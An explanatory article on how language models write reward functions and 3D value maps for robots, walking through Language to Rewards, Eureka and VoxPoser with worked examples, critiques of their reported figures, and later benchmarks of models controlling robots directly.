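# Reward functions and cost maps written by language models for robot control

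## What does it mean for a language model to write a reward or a cost map?

A robot arm needs a target position or torque for each motor many times a second, but a large language model produces text. One way to connect the two is to have the language model write an objective, a short program that scores how well the robot is doing, and have a separate algorithm search for the movements that score best. The objective may be a reward function, which gives a number to each situation the robot can be in, or a cost map, which marks where in the space around it the robot should and should not go.

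Three systems from 2023 show the range of what a language model can write. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), the model sets the terms of a reward, which a planner then optimizes in real time. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), it writes whole reward programs and revises them based on training results. In *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), it writes code that fills a 3D grid with values used to plan a robot arm's motion.

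A reward or cost map gives the robot an objective, which is close enough to language for a language model to write and precise enough for an algorithm to optimise. Motor commands are harder for the model to write because, as Yu and colleagues point out, they depend on the particular hardware and seldom appear in the text that language models learn from. People also tend to give instructions as outcomes ("stand up") and hardly ever as torques at the hip. A common workaround was to let the model call ready-made skills such as "move to this point" or "open the gripper", but then the robot can do only what somebody has already built a skill for.

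### Policies, rewards and costs

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. A reward function is a program that assigns a number to each state and action. The goal is to maximise the total of those numbers over time, so a state that looks good for one step can be a bad one to stay in for two hundred. Many algorithms also discount later rewards slightly, so that the same reward counts for more if it comes sooner. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the goal is to minimise it.

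Two kinds of algorithm turn a reward into movement. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error, adjusting it to collect more reward. For robots, this training mostly happens in a simulator. Once training ends, the policy runs without the reward function. Model predictive control (MPC) plans actions without training a policy. It uses a model of the world, often a physics simulator, to try out short sequences of actions, and picks the sequence with the highest total reward. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner then plans again from the robot's new state.

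Anyone writing a reward can change it and see the new behaviour almost at once under MPC, but RL requires a training run for every draft.

Rewards can also be sparse or dense. A sparse reward is given only for success, for example 1 if the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. It is easy to write correctly but difficult to learn from, because a robot that starts with random movements may never open the drawer, and a series of zeros doesn't show which attempt came closest. A dense reward also gives credit for progress, such as moving the hand towards the handle. Adding such intermediate rewards is called reward shaping.

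### The reward design problem

The reward that a robot optimises is a different thing from the score its designer cares about. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto drew this distinction in 2009, and later work on automated reward writing took it over. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such methods by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, states the problem this way:

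R* ∈ arg max E[ F( A_M(R) ) ], taken over all candidate rewards R

In the formula, R is a candidate reward function and M is the environment, which includes the robot and its surroundings. A_M is a learning procedure that uses R to train a policy in M. F gives the trained policy a task score, which Ma and colleagues call its fitness. E is the average over training runs, since two runs with the same reward seldom produce the same policy. The problem is to find the reward whose trained policies get the highest average task score.

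For example, a robot may have to lift a cube and hold it at a marked height for two seconds. The reward might add up three terms, for reaching the cube, lifting it and holding it steady. The task score F is the fraction of attempts that end in a successful hold, regardless of those three terms. If the trained policy succeeds in eight of ten attempts, F = 0.8.

The formula doesn't require R to resemble F. A reward full of odd bonuses is good if the policy trained on it holds the cube. Evaluating a reward function takes a lot of computation because F can't be determined from its text without first training a policy. In the version that Ma and colleagues use, every component is written as code. The language model receives a sentence describing the task and returns the source code of R. Many benchmarks already include a human-written reward, called the reference reward, which experimenters withhold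 from the model.

F deserves some suspicion too. A person chose it, and it may miss things that the designer would have objected to on sight.

### Why writing rewards was a bottleneck

Before language models wrote reward functions, people mostly guessed at one, trained with it, watched the result and revised their guess. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 RL practitioners from two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the previous year. Half had most recently worked on a robotics task. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error.

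Ma and colleagues cite this survey as part of their case for Eureka, and add that 89% of those polled called their rewards sub-optimal. That figure is probably a share of answers rather than of people. The survey asked whether respondents had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and allowed several answers. Seven had seen the agent exploit a loophole in the reward, thirteen had seen it stall and had changed the reward, eleven had seen it stall and had changed the learning algorithm or its settings, and four had seen no such trouble. The first three answers make up 31 of the 35 given, or 89%. At most 20 of the 24 respondents, or 83%, saw a problem. The picture is much the same either way, though the sample is small.

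In a second, more telling study in the same paper, Booth and colleagues watched 30 people with RL training design a reward for a toy problem. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its task score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants had only four numbers to choose, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose best possible policy failed the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

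The usual cause was grading states one at a time. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best (1), that being hungry and thirsty was worst (−1), and that being hungry but not thirsty (0.3) was better than being fed but thirsty (−0.35). Under that reward the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each judgement sounds reasonable on its own. Drinking gives a reward of 0.3 on every step without risk, while a trip to the food tends to end in a thirsty walk back at −1 a step. Most participants (83%) graded states in this way, and only 30% mentioned how reward adds up over time.

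Of the 30 participants, 29 also shaped their rewards by adding intermediate rewards, even though every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward.

Booth and colleagues also tested the effect of the learning procedure, the A_M in the formula. They took 107 of the participants' reward functions and trained agents on each with four standard RL algorithms. The rankings of the reward functions barely agreed between algorithms, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. One reward led to a total task score of 232,055 under one algorithm and 107 under another. It seems that a reward can be judged only together with the algorithm that will optimise it, and that reading the code is a weak test. All of these results come from a single toy world, and seven of the 30 "experts" were advanced undergraduates, so the exact percentages should be treated with caution. Still, choosing four numbers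 for a small grid is about as easy as reward design gets, and designing a reward for a robot hand with twenty joints is much harder.

### One instruction as a reward program

Huang and colleagues use the instruction "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase" to introduce their method, and it serves equally well for rewards. A minimal reward program for it could look like this:

```python
def reward(state):
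    reach = -distance(state.gripper, state.handle)       # in metres
    pull  = state.drawer_opening                         # 0 = shut, 1 = fully open
    near  = distance(state.gripper, state.vase) < 0.15   # within 15 cm?
    avoid = -1 if near else 0
    return 1 * reach + 5 * pull + 2 * avoid
```

The reward is −0.4 per step when the gripper is 40 cm from the handle and the drawer is shut. It rises to 0 when the gripper is on the handle, to 2.5 when the drawer is half open, and to 5 when the drawer is fully open. Each step with the gripper within 15 cm of the vase has a cost of 2.

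The language model's part ends with this text, but writing it takes a fair amount of judgement. The instruction does not mention a handle, or that a hand must reach the handle before it can pull. It also does not specify how much distance "watch out" requires, or how to weigh opening the drawer against the risk to the vase. The model has to supply all of these details from general knowledge, and it can make mistakes. When Yu and colleagues had a model write reward code for opening a drawer without first describing the motion in words, it often left out the term for reaching the handle.

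The optimiser then uses this reward. Under RL, the first attempts are more or less random. Some happen to bring the gripper nearer the handle and lose less reward, and training makes such movements more common. Eventually an attempt moves the drawer and gains reward from the pull term, and the policy shifts towards pulling. This takes many steps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a million training steps for each candidate reward in one simulated button-pressing task.

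Under MPC, the planner simulates perhaps the next second of movement for many action sequences. When the hand is 40 cm from the handle, possibly none of them opens the drawer in that time, so the pull term is zero for all of them and their scores differ only in the reach and avoid terms. Once the hand is on the handle, the pull term determines which sequence scores best. If somebody moves the vase while the robot is moving, the next plan uses the vase's new position.

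The program above contains a mistake of the kind that the grid-world participants made. Each line looks sensible, and the error is visible only when the points are added up. Suppose the direct route to the handle passes within 15 cm of the vase for three steps, and a safe detour takes two steps longer. The direct route loses 3 × 2 = 6 points to the avoid term. The detour opens the drawer two steps later, which loses a little over 10 points, at 5 points per step. A good optimiser will therefore take the direct route past the vase. If the avoid weight is raised from 2 to 10, the direct route loses 30 points and the optimiser will take the detour.

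Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores highly on the written reward but fails to do what the designer wanted. The avoid term here checks only the gripper, so a policy could knock the vase over with the robot's elbow without penalty. The optimiser would be working correctly, but it would have found a high-scoring behaviour that whoever wrote the reward did not think of.

### The same instruction as a 3D grid

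The other form of objective divides the space in front of the robot into small cubes and gives each one a number for how desirable it is for the gripper, or for an object, to be there. Huang and colleagues call this a value map. The language model does not type in the numbers cell by cell. It writes code that asks a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images as well as text, where the handle and the vase are, and then fills in the cells around them. In simplified form:

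```python
handle = find("top drawer handle")
vase   = find("vase")
grid   = -10 * distance_from(handle)    # 0 at the handle, -4 at 40 cm
grid[within_cm(vase, 15)] -= 10         # a dip around the vase
```

The values in the grid now rise toward the handle, to attract the gripper, and fall toward the vase, to repel it. A motion planner looks for the path through the grid with the highest total value. This is the same as minimizing the cost −Σ V(p), where p runs over the cells on the path and V(p) is the value in each cell.

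With cells 10 cm wide and values rounded to whole numbers, a straight path from 40 cm away crosses cells worth −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, a total of −10. If two of the middle cells lie within 15 cm of the vase, each is worth 10 less and the total drops to −30. A path that first steps sideways might cross −4, −4, −3, −2, −1, −1 and 0, for a total of −15. The planner takes the detour because its total is higher, without needing a trained policy.

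This grid only guides the gripper to the handle, because nothing in it represents the drawer being open. Pulling the drawer open requires a second grid, with the highest value at the point in front of the cabinet where the handle should end up and the same low values around the vase. Huang and colleagues therefore have the language model split an instruction into phases, such as grasping the handle and then pulling the drawer open, and write maps for each phase.

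A reward program can refer to anything the simulator tracks, such as how far the drawer is open, how fast the hand moves or how hard it presses. On a physical robot, those quantities have to be measured or estimated before a planner can use the reward. A value map gets its positions directly from the cameras, but a single number per cell can express only where to be, so Huang and colleagues add separate maps for the gripper's orientation, its speed and whether it is open or closed. Robots that drive or walk use a similar two-dimensional map, called a costmap, in which each cell holds the penalty for crossing that patch of ground.

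## How does Language to Rewards turn an instruction into motion?

For Language to Rewards, Yu and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote a fixed set of reward terms for each robot. The language model chooses which terms to switch on and sets a target for each, instead of writing a free-form reward program like the drawer example above. It does this in two steps, each with its own prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4. A planner then uses the resulting reward to search for the robot's movements.

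### Filling in a form, then writing the code

The first prompt contains a fill-in-the-blank form that describes robot motion in plain English. The form for a four-legged robot has lines for the tilt and height of the torso, the heading or turning speed, and the destination or walking speed. Optional lines cover each foot, such as how high to lift it and how often it should step. Each blank takes either a number, with a default value, or a choice from a short list. The prompt also supplies a few facts about the robot, such as the height of its torso, which is about 0.3 m on four feet and 0.65 m standing upright on two. It gives no solved examples. It tells GPT-4 to assume that the robot can do anything, which leaves the planner to determine what is physically possible.

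The second prompt asks GPT-4 to turn the completed form into code. It lists the functions that the code may call, forbids inventing new ones, and asks for a best guess wherever a value is uncertain. It includes one sample answer, which shows the format and doesn't teach any particular task. For the instruction "Open the drawer", the code comes down to three calls:

```python
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "drawer_handle")  # bring the palm to the handle
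set_joint_fraction_reward("drawer", 1)           # 1 = fully open
execute_plan()
```

The first two calls each set a target for a reward term that the researchers had already written, and the third starts the planner. The code contains no arithmetic.

### The reward formula

All the terms fit into one formula:

R(s, a) = − Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ( rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ) )

R is the reward for taking action a in state s, and i indexes the terms. Each residual rᵢ is the amount by which the robot misses a target, and the parameter ψᵢ sets that target. For torso height h, the residual is h − ψ. The norm nᵢ turns the residual into a nonnegative number that is smallest when the residual is zero. In the experiments, this number is the square of the residual. The weight wᵢ, also nonnegative, sets how much a miss on that term lowers the reward. Because of the minus sign, the highest possible reward is 0, which the robot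 gets when it meets every target.

Suppose an instruction sets one target for the height of the torso and another for the height of a paw, and the robot can't quite manage both. Motion A misses the torso target by 0.10 m and meets the paw target. Motion B meets the torso target and misses the paw target by 0.10 m. If both weights are 1, each motion scores −0.10² = −0.01, a tie. With a weight of 1 on the torso and 3 on the paw, the scores are:

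A: −(1 × 0.10² + 3 × 0²) = −0.01

B: −(1 × 0² + 3 × 0.10²) = −0.03

A now scores higher, so the planner chooses it. A compromise would score higher than either motion, because halving an error cuts its squared-error penalty to a quarter. If the two errors always add up to 0.10 m, the best motion under these weights misses the torso target by 7.5 cm and the paw target by 2.5 cm, for a score of −0.0075. A higher weight therefore reduces the error on a term but doesn't guarantee that the robot meets the target.

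In the main text, Yu and colleagues describe the language model as setting both the targets and the weights, but the appendix describes a more limited role. The researchers chose default weights that bring the terms to about the same magnitude, and the model can disable a term by setting its weight to zero. The defaults are 1 for torso height and 2 for foot height, so A would beat B here too. People had therefore settled most of the trade-offs before GPT-4 received an instruction. This design avoids much of the risk of badly balanced weights, like the one that sent the gripper past the vase, but it also gives the model little control over which terms matter most.

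### Finding the movements

The planner is MuJoCo MPC, an open-source program for model predictive control with the MuJoCo physics simulator. Yu and colleagues used a different search method for each robot. For the quadruped they chose iLQG, which tends to produce smooth, accurate motion. It uses derivatives to improve a plan, so the formula requires norms that can be differentiated twice. For the robot hand they chose Predictive Sampling, which tries random variations of the current plan and keeps the best one. It needs no derivatives and works better when a small change in the action abruptly changes the outcome, as when a finger touches or misses an object.

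### What the system could do in simulation

The evaluation covered 17 simulated tasks, nine for a quadruped with 12 joints and eight for a seven-joint arm carrying a hand with 20 joints. Some tasks mainly tested interpretation. In one, the robot is told that it is early in the morning and asked to head towards the sun, so it should face east. Others required difficult movement, such as standing upright on two back feet. Each task had a concrete test of success, such as keeping a lifted object above 0.4 m for one second.

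For each task, Yu and colleagues generated 10 responses from the language model and ran the planner 50 times on each. They report that the system solved about 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Code as Policies, an earlier approach in which the language model writes a program that combines ready-made skills. The reward-based system did clearly better on 11 of the 17 tasks and about as well on the other six.

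Yu and colleagues plot a pass rate, the share of tasks that a system can solve if it writes several programs and keeps the best one. The 90% appears to be this kind of figure, so a user who gives one instruction and gets one program could succeed less often.

The 50% also depends on the skills Code as Policies was given. For the hand, it could move the palm to a position, open the fingers and close them. It succeeded at "touch the object" but had no skill for turning anything. In one sample for the faucet task, the program moves the hand to the faucet handle, then closes and opens the fingers without turning the handle. Rewards don't require a turning skill, because the planner can find motions that bring the valve to its target angle.

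A second comparison removed the motion description, so GPT-4 had to write reward code directly from the instruction. This is the version that often left out the drawer handle. Its sample code for the faucet has a similar gap, because it only sets the valve to open and nothing guides the hand to the valve.

Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's knowledge of motion, which the description step brings out. The human-written form probably contributed too, because it already includes the step that the shorter version tended to miss. In its first line for the robot hand, the palm should move close to something, and the model only has to choose what.

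When the reward was correct, the planner succeeded almost every time on most tasks. Results varied more for standing on two feet and setting a banana upright, which require quick balancing or precise handling.

### Corrections in conversation

Because the planner needs no training, a user can watch the robot and change the reward by talking to the system. Yu and colleagues used four instructions to teach the simulated quadruped to moonwalk. They first got it to stand up on its back legs, then told the system not to hold the front paws at a particular height, and then asked for a moonwalk in that posture. The result was wrong, so in the fourth instruction they explained that the robot should walk backward at 0.5 m/s while its feet swing as if they were moving forward.

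In another demonstration, the user told the robot hand to open a drawer, put an apple in it, let go and move away, and then close the drawer. Each instruction produced a new set of targets. The user had to put the steps in order because the system's rewards can't change over time, so a single reward could not specify an open drawer first and a closed one later.

Yu and colleagues name three other limits. Someone has to write a new form by hand for each type of robot body. Some goals, such as "walk gracefully", are hard to put into words. The model can only adjust existing terms, which makes the system more stable but less flexible. Eureka removes this last limit by having the model write the whole reward, and the paper compares the two approaches directly.

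### Pushing and grasping with a real arm

Yu and colleagues also tried the method on a physical robot arm, which pushed and grasped objects on a table. An object detector and a depth camera estimated a 3D box around each object, and the planner used these boxes in its simulation.

In simulation, the planner had found fast, agile movements that real hardware could not perform. Yu and colleagues therefore had to write an extra reward term themselves to steady the motion and make it safe for the hardware. The term penalises the gripper and joints for exceeding set speeds and discourages fast movement of the object. It also encourages the gripper to stay open until it is close to the object and then to close, which makes the grasp cleaner. The demonstrations show that the language model's reward code, with this addition, can drive a real arm, but the researchers give no success rate for them.

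### Can language models now control robots directly?

Language to Rewards assumes that language models are bad at writing low-level robot commands. By late 2026, general-purpose models were operating robots without any reward function. How well this works depends on what the commands control.

For individual joints, the premise has held up fairly well. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reported tests at Anthropic that connected several language models to robots in different ways. Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce one. Berman and colleagues removed this handicap by pausing the simulator between commands. Even so, no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor, whether it commanded the joints, wrote a controller or trained a policy. With an arm, the models only had to specify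 how the gripper should move, but the best one completed 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks.

Results for arms improved sharply within months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The model can specify exact gripper positions itself, although it pauses for seconds between moves, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. It briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tabletop tasks, ahead of models built specifically for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that it did best on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, and struggled with precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack.

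The software between the model and the robot greatly affected the success rate. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts with the RoboDojo team's own software. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 69.9% with the same model and no guidance on individual tasks. In this system, the model writes a short piece of Python, reads the result and decides on the next step. It can call 14 general tools, including one that moves the gripper to a given position. A separate vision model outlines each object, and the system calculates the object's position using ordinary geometry, so the language model never has to judge a distance.

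Adding about a page of written advice per task raised the success rate to 85.0%. The advice for plugging in a charger covers the angle of the hand and when to let go. It raised successes on that task from 9 to 28 out of 30. In tests on physical two-armed robots, where a related model wrote the code, the system succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts.

HexaShell is similar to Code as Policies, which solved only half of Yu and colleagues' tasks. In both, people write basic commands and a language model combines them. The two scores aren't comparable because the benchmarks differ, but HexaShell's newer result suggests that the 2023 comparison reflected a short list of skills and the language models available then more than any lasting advantage of rewards.

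Language models can also write the controller itself. Kumar (2026), in *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, had a coding agent study images and logs from each failed attempt and then rewrite the robot's control program, without designing a reward or training a policy. In simulation, the agent needed three calls to the model to produce a program that lifted a cube every time, and two for one that put a can in a bin every time. The program for stacking one cube on another reached a 91% success rate after 20 versions. The agent also found a sign error in the code that converted camera pixels into positions, which changing a reward could not have fixed. A second coding agent, given the same tasks, solved none of them.

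Humanoids are harder to control. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published a test on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The models wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model practised five times on each of ten household and industrial tasks, kept only its notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. None put any laundry in the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 dishwasher attempts.

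Long jobs are harder still. Robots' Last Exam, another benchmark from the same week, tested nine models on 16 complete workflows in places such as cafés and warehouses. According to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report, none of the models finished a workflow with a simulated humanoid body. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five workflows with free-floating grippers instead, and it completed 46 of 80 short, separate tasks.

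Robots are also slower and more expensive to run when a language model has to reason between movements. Laurente-Ticong describes a physical test in which Astra needed a median of 16.6 minutes to stand three bottles upright, at an average cost of $164 per attempt. New control software let it send several commands at once, which cut these figures to 4 minutes and about $13. Language to Rewards calls its language model only when the user gives an instruction, and the planner handles everything in between.

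Berman and colleagues also had the same models write controllers in Python and train policies by RL, including writing the reward, on three small control problems. Nearly all the models did worse with RL. The exception was a pinball-like game, where GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy. The comparison is a little unfair to rewards, because the models also had to set up the training environment and choose the learning settings, and any of these steps could have gone wrong.

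For moving and sorting objects with an arm, a language model that issues commands through good tools is now a serious alternative to one that writes rewards. The case for rewards is stronger where the robot must react many times a second. Slipping objects were the most common cause of failure in HexaShell, and Gao and colleagues trace the slips to the grasping and motion software beneath the language model, where written advice cannot help. The humanoid test also relied on a separate controller for balance. Engineers commonly train such controllers with RL, which still requires a reward function.

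## How does Eureka search for a reward function?

Eureka automates the trial and error that most reward designers do by hand. GPT-4 writes a batch of complete reward programs, RL trains a policy under each one, and GPT-4 then revises the most successful program using a record of its training run. GPT-4 chooses what to measure, how to convert each measurement into reward and how much weight to give it, because Ma and colleagues gave it no template or list of permitted terms.

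### The search, step by step

In outline, the algorithm runs like this:

```
prompt = task description + environment code + general advice
best = none
repeat for 5 rounds:
    GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs from the prompt
    RL trains one policy under each program
    F gives each policy a task score
    winner = this round's highest-scoring program
    if winner beats best: best = winner
    prompt = original prompt + winner + notes on its training
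return best
```

GPT-4 learns from the environment code what it can measure. A script copies the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations and leaves out the reference reward. For a humanoid, this code includes variables for the torso's position and velocity, the joint angles and the force sensor readings. Trimming the code keeps the prompt short and cheap, and it hides the simulator's internal workings. The general advice, which is the same for every task, is that GPT-4 must use only variables that appear in the code and must return each component of the reward separately as well as the total.

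Eureka usually uses the benchmark's own task description, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible". Some descriptions are poor. The one for DoorCloseInward asks for a closed door to be opened, but the task's success test requires the door handles to end up close together. GPT-4 had only the task's name and the scores to indicate that the door should be closed.

GPT-4 writes the 16 programs independently. Some crash, but it is unlikely that all 16 will. If each program had a 75% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 crashed would be 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%. In every environment, Ma and colleagues got at least one working program in the first round. Working programs also differ a lot in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task in which all eight programs ran. The best program led to a policy that succeeded 89%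 of the time, and the worst led to one that never succeeded.

Each round starts from the best reward program of the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. GPT-4 receives only that program and the notes on its training, not older drafts. Eureka keeps a separate copy of the best program found so far, in case later rounds do worse.

This kind of search can get stuck improving a mediocre idea, so Ma and colleagues run the whole search five times from scratch for each task. That makes up to 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 candidate programs, each with its own training run. One search takes less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. They then run training five more times with the best program and report the average score.

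Eureka gives every candidate in a round a full training run, even those that perform badly. *ORSO* (2024) instead selects among candidate rewards during training, and at its largest budget it reached a 56% higher task reward than naive selection.

### Reward reflection

A task score of zero shows that a reward function failed, but not which part of it to change. Eureka therefore gives GPT-4 more detail in a text called reward reflection. At about ten checkpoints during training, Eureka records the value of every reward component, the task score and the length of the attempts. The text lists each set of values in order, with its maximum, mean and minimum.

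Eureka also gives GPT-4 the same three pieces of advice every time. If the policy almost never succeeds, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. If a component hardly changes during training, RL cannot optimise it as written, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or discard it. If one component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale it to a suitable range.

In one search for a humanoid running reward, the speed component rose from 1.05 to 204 during training, while the posture component stayed at about 3.3. The reward function took the exponential of the forward speed, so a little extra speed raised the reward far more than any change in posture could. GPT-4's next version divided the speed by five before taking the exponential, which reduces a value of 204 to about 3, and added a penalty for energy use. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

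In the same revision, GPT-4 divided the torso height by ten. It wrote in a code comment that this was to balance the posture component, but the change made an already flat component even flatter.

### What an edit looks like

Ma and colleagues illustrate the search with a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. In simplified form, the program changes as follows:

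```python
# before
rotation = exp(-20 * rot_diff)
distance = min_distance      # nearest fingertip to object, in metres
total = rotation + distance

# after
rotation = exp(-30 * rot_diff)
distance = exp(-10 * min_distance)
penalty  = exp(-5 * (spin - 0.5)) if spin > 0.5 else 0
total = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * distance - 0.2 * penalty
```

Ma and colleagues call the number in the rotation term, 20 in the old version and 30 in the new one, a temperature. It sets how quickly the reward falls as the object turns away from its target. The old term is worth 0.71 at 30 degrees off target and 0.05 at 90 degrees, while the new one is worth 0.60 and 0.01. The higher number makes the term stricter, but it also leaves less reward to guide a policy that is still far from the target.

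The distance term in the old program rewarded the hand for staying away from the object. It added the distance itself to the reward, so a fingertip 10 cm from the object earned 0.10 and one at 1 cm earned only 0.01. GPT-4 changed the form of the term, and the same two distances now earn 0.37 and 0.90.

The third change adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but the new term has an error of its own. Contrary to what the term's name suggests, the penalty shrinks as the speed rises above the threshold of 0.5. It is 1 just above the threshold, 0.08 at twice the threshold, and close to zero at four times the threshold.

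The same error appears in the full record of a revision that Ma and colleagues print for this task. GPT-4 adds a spin penalty with the same inverted shape but different numbers, and the task score still rises from 9.29 to 10.43. Eureka can tolerate mistakes like this because it ranks programs by the behaviour they produce, so an inverted penalty survives if it does no harm in training or happens to help.

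### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 different robots in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on GPUs and trains policies fast enough to test hundreds of candidate reward functions. Nine of the tasks come with the simulator and range from balancing a pole on a cart to turning an object in a robot hand. Each has its own task score, such as forward speed for the running robots. The other 20 come from a benchmark called Bidexterous Manipulation, in which a pair of robot hands has to throw and catch objects, open a bottle or pour from a kettle. Their task score is essentially the success rate.

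Eureka matched or beat the reference reward on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, for a total of 24 out of 29 (83%). The paper's abstract describes this as outperforming human experts on 83% of tasks, but the count includes ties.

The abstract's other headline figure, an average improvement of 52%, uses the human-normalised score:

score = (E − S) / |H − S|

E is the task score of policies trained on Eureka's reward, and H is the task score of policies trained on the reference reward. S is the task score of policies trained with the task score itself as the reward, which is usually sparse. A normalised score of 0 means Eureka's reward was no better than using the task score as the reward, and 1 means it was as good as the reference reward.

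When the reference reward barely improves on S, the denominator of this measure is small, so a modest gain produces a huge score. Ma and colleagues therefore limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Without this limit, one of their rewards for opening a cabinet scores 11.98.

An independent rerun shows how much this matters. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Eureka on seven of the Isaac tasks with the newer model GPT-4o and a budget of 80 programs, equal to one of Eureka's five searches. The table gives their task scores and the normalised score calculated for each task.

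| Task | S | H | E | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (run) | 0.14 | 6.75 | 5.77 | 0.85 |
| Humanoid (run) | 3.01 | 5.89 | 5.44 | 0.84 |
| Anymal (follow set speeds) | −2.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Quadcopter (hover) | −1.35 | −0.08 | −0.03 | 1.04 |
| ShadowHand (turn an object) | 0.04 | 8.56 | 12.27 | 1.44 |
| AllegroHand (turn an object) | 0.03 | 11.41 | 22.55 | 1.98 |
| FrankaCabinet (open a cabinet) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 6.86 |

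The average is 2.00 with the cabinet task and 1.19 without it, so the apparent doubling of human performance comes mostly from that one task. Eureka was clearly better at turning objects in a hand, about level at hovering and following set speeds, and somewhat worse at running. On the cabinet, the reference reward succeeded only 11% of the time, so Eureka's 52% is a real improvement, but over a very weak baseline.

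Eureka's results also depend on the language model. Ma and colleagues found that Eureka did worse with GPT-3.5 but still matched or beat the reference reward on most Isaac tasks. The rerun was less favourable to small models. Eureka averaged 0.63 with GPT-4o-mini, and on three two-handed tasks, including block stacking, its success rate was less than half the reference reward's even when it was allowed 512 programs. Gao, Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival search method, so they had little reason to make Eureka perform well, but they gave every method the same number of programs.

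Eureka works in more than one simulator. Ma and colleagues also ran it on a humanoid in MuJoCo, where the code represents the robot's state in a quite different format. They changed only a formatting instruction in the prompt. The humanoid reached a forward speed of 7.68 when trained with Eureka's reward, compared with 5.92 when trained with the official reward.

### Free-form rewards against fixed terms

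Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with Language to Rewards on the same 29 tasks. For Language to Rewards, they wrote a form and a set of reward terms for each Isaac task, and one shared set for all the two-handed tasks. Where possible they built the terms from parts of the reference rewards, so Language to Rewards had access to human work that Eureka did not. Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, and much worse on tasks with many joints. It was already behind after Eureka's first round, when both had produced the same number of rewards.

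In the kettle task, the robot has to hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other, and bring the kettle's spout to the bucket. The Language to Rewards program consists of calls that each minimise one distance, such as spout to bucket handle or right palm to kettle handle. These fixed terms count every distance equally and cannot make the robot grasp before pouring. The resulting policy succeeded in 7% of attempts.

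The comparison is slightly unfair to Language to Rewards. Yu and colleagues built it for real-time planning with corrections from a user, but here it had to produce a reward for RL without corrections. Its results also depend on the quality of the hand-written terms, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much human tuning would be fair. The experiment still shows that a fixed set of equally weighted terms is a poor basis for training robot hands.

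### Does the feedback help?

Eureka searches for a good reward function by having GPT-4 write many programs and revise the best. To test whether revision helps, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 programs in a single round, as many as it normally writes in two. The single round did worse on both benchmarks, and they conclude that the evolutionary search is indispensable.

Later evidence suggests that conclusion is too strong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ran Eureka on ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark for a simulated robot arm, and split the same total number of programs into different numbers of rounds. With 80 programs, a single round did about as well as five rounds of 16, with a success rate 0.01 higher. With 16 programs, the number of rounds had no effect on seven of the ten tasks, but on opening a drawer, inserting a peg and placing an object, one round of 16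 did worst and more rounds did better.

Revision therefore seems to help most when there are few programs and the first drafts are poor. That would also fit Ma and colleagues' result, since they used an older model on tasks that are mostly harder than those in Meta-World. With a strong model and enough computing power, sampling many programs gives much of the same benefit, and all 80 training runs can happen at the same time.

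Ma and colleagues also tested reward reflection by removing the component values from the feedback and giving GPT-4 only the task scores. On the Isaac tasks, the average normalised score fell by 28.6%, with the largest drops on robots with many joints. They averaged this result over all the searches because the average shows more clearly how the model's revisions change, whereas their other experiments report the best search. The loss could be smaller for someone who runs five searches and keeps the best.

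*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports no clear benefit from feedback on individual reward components across nine tasks and three search methods, including Eureka. Three tasks involved moving a simple simulated body and six involved a single arm, so none had the many interacting parts of a robot hand. Feedback on component values may matter mainly when the reward has many components to get wrong.

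### Starting from a human reward

Eureka can also start from an existing reward. Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4's first draft with the reference reward and let the search continue as usual. They tried this on several two-handed tasks, including some where the reference reward had done better than Eureka and some where it had done worse. On every task, the result was better than both the reference reward and Eureka without a starting reward.

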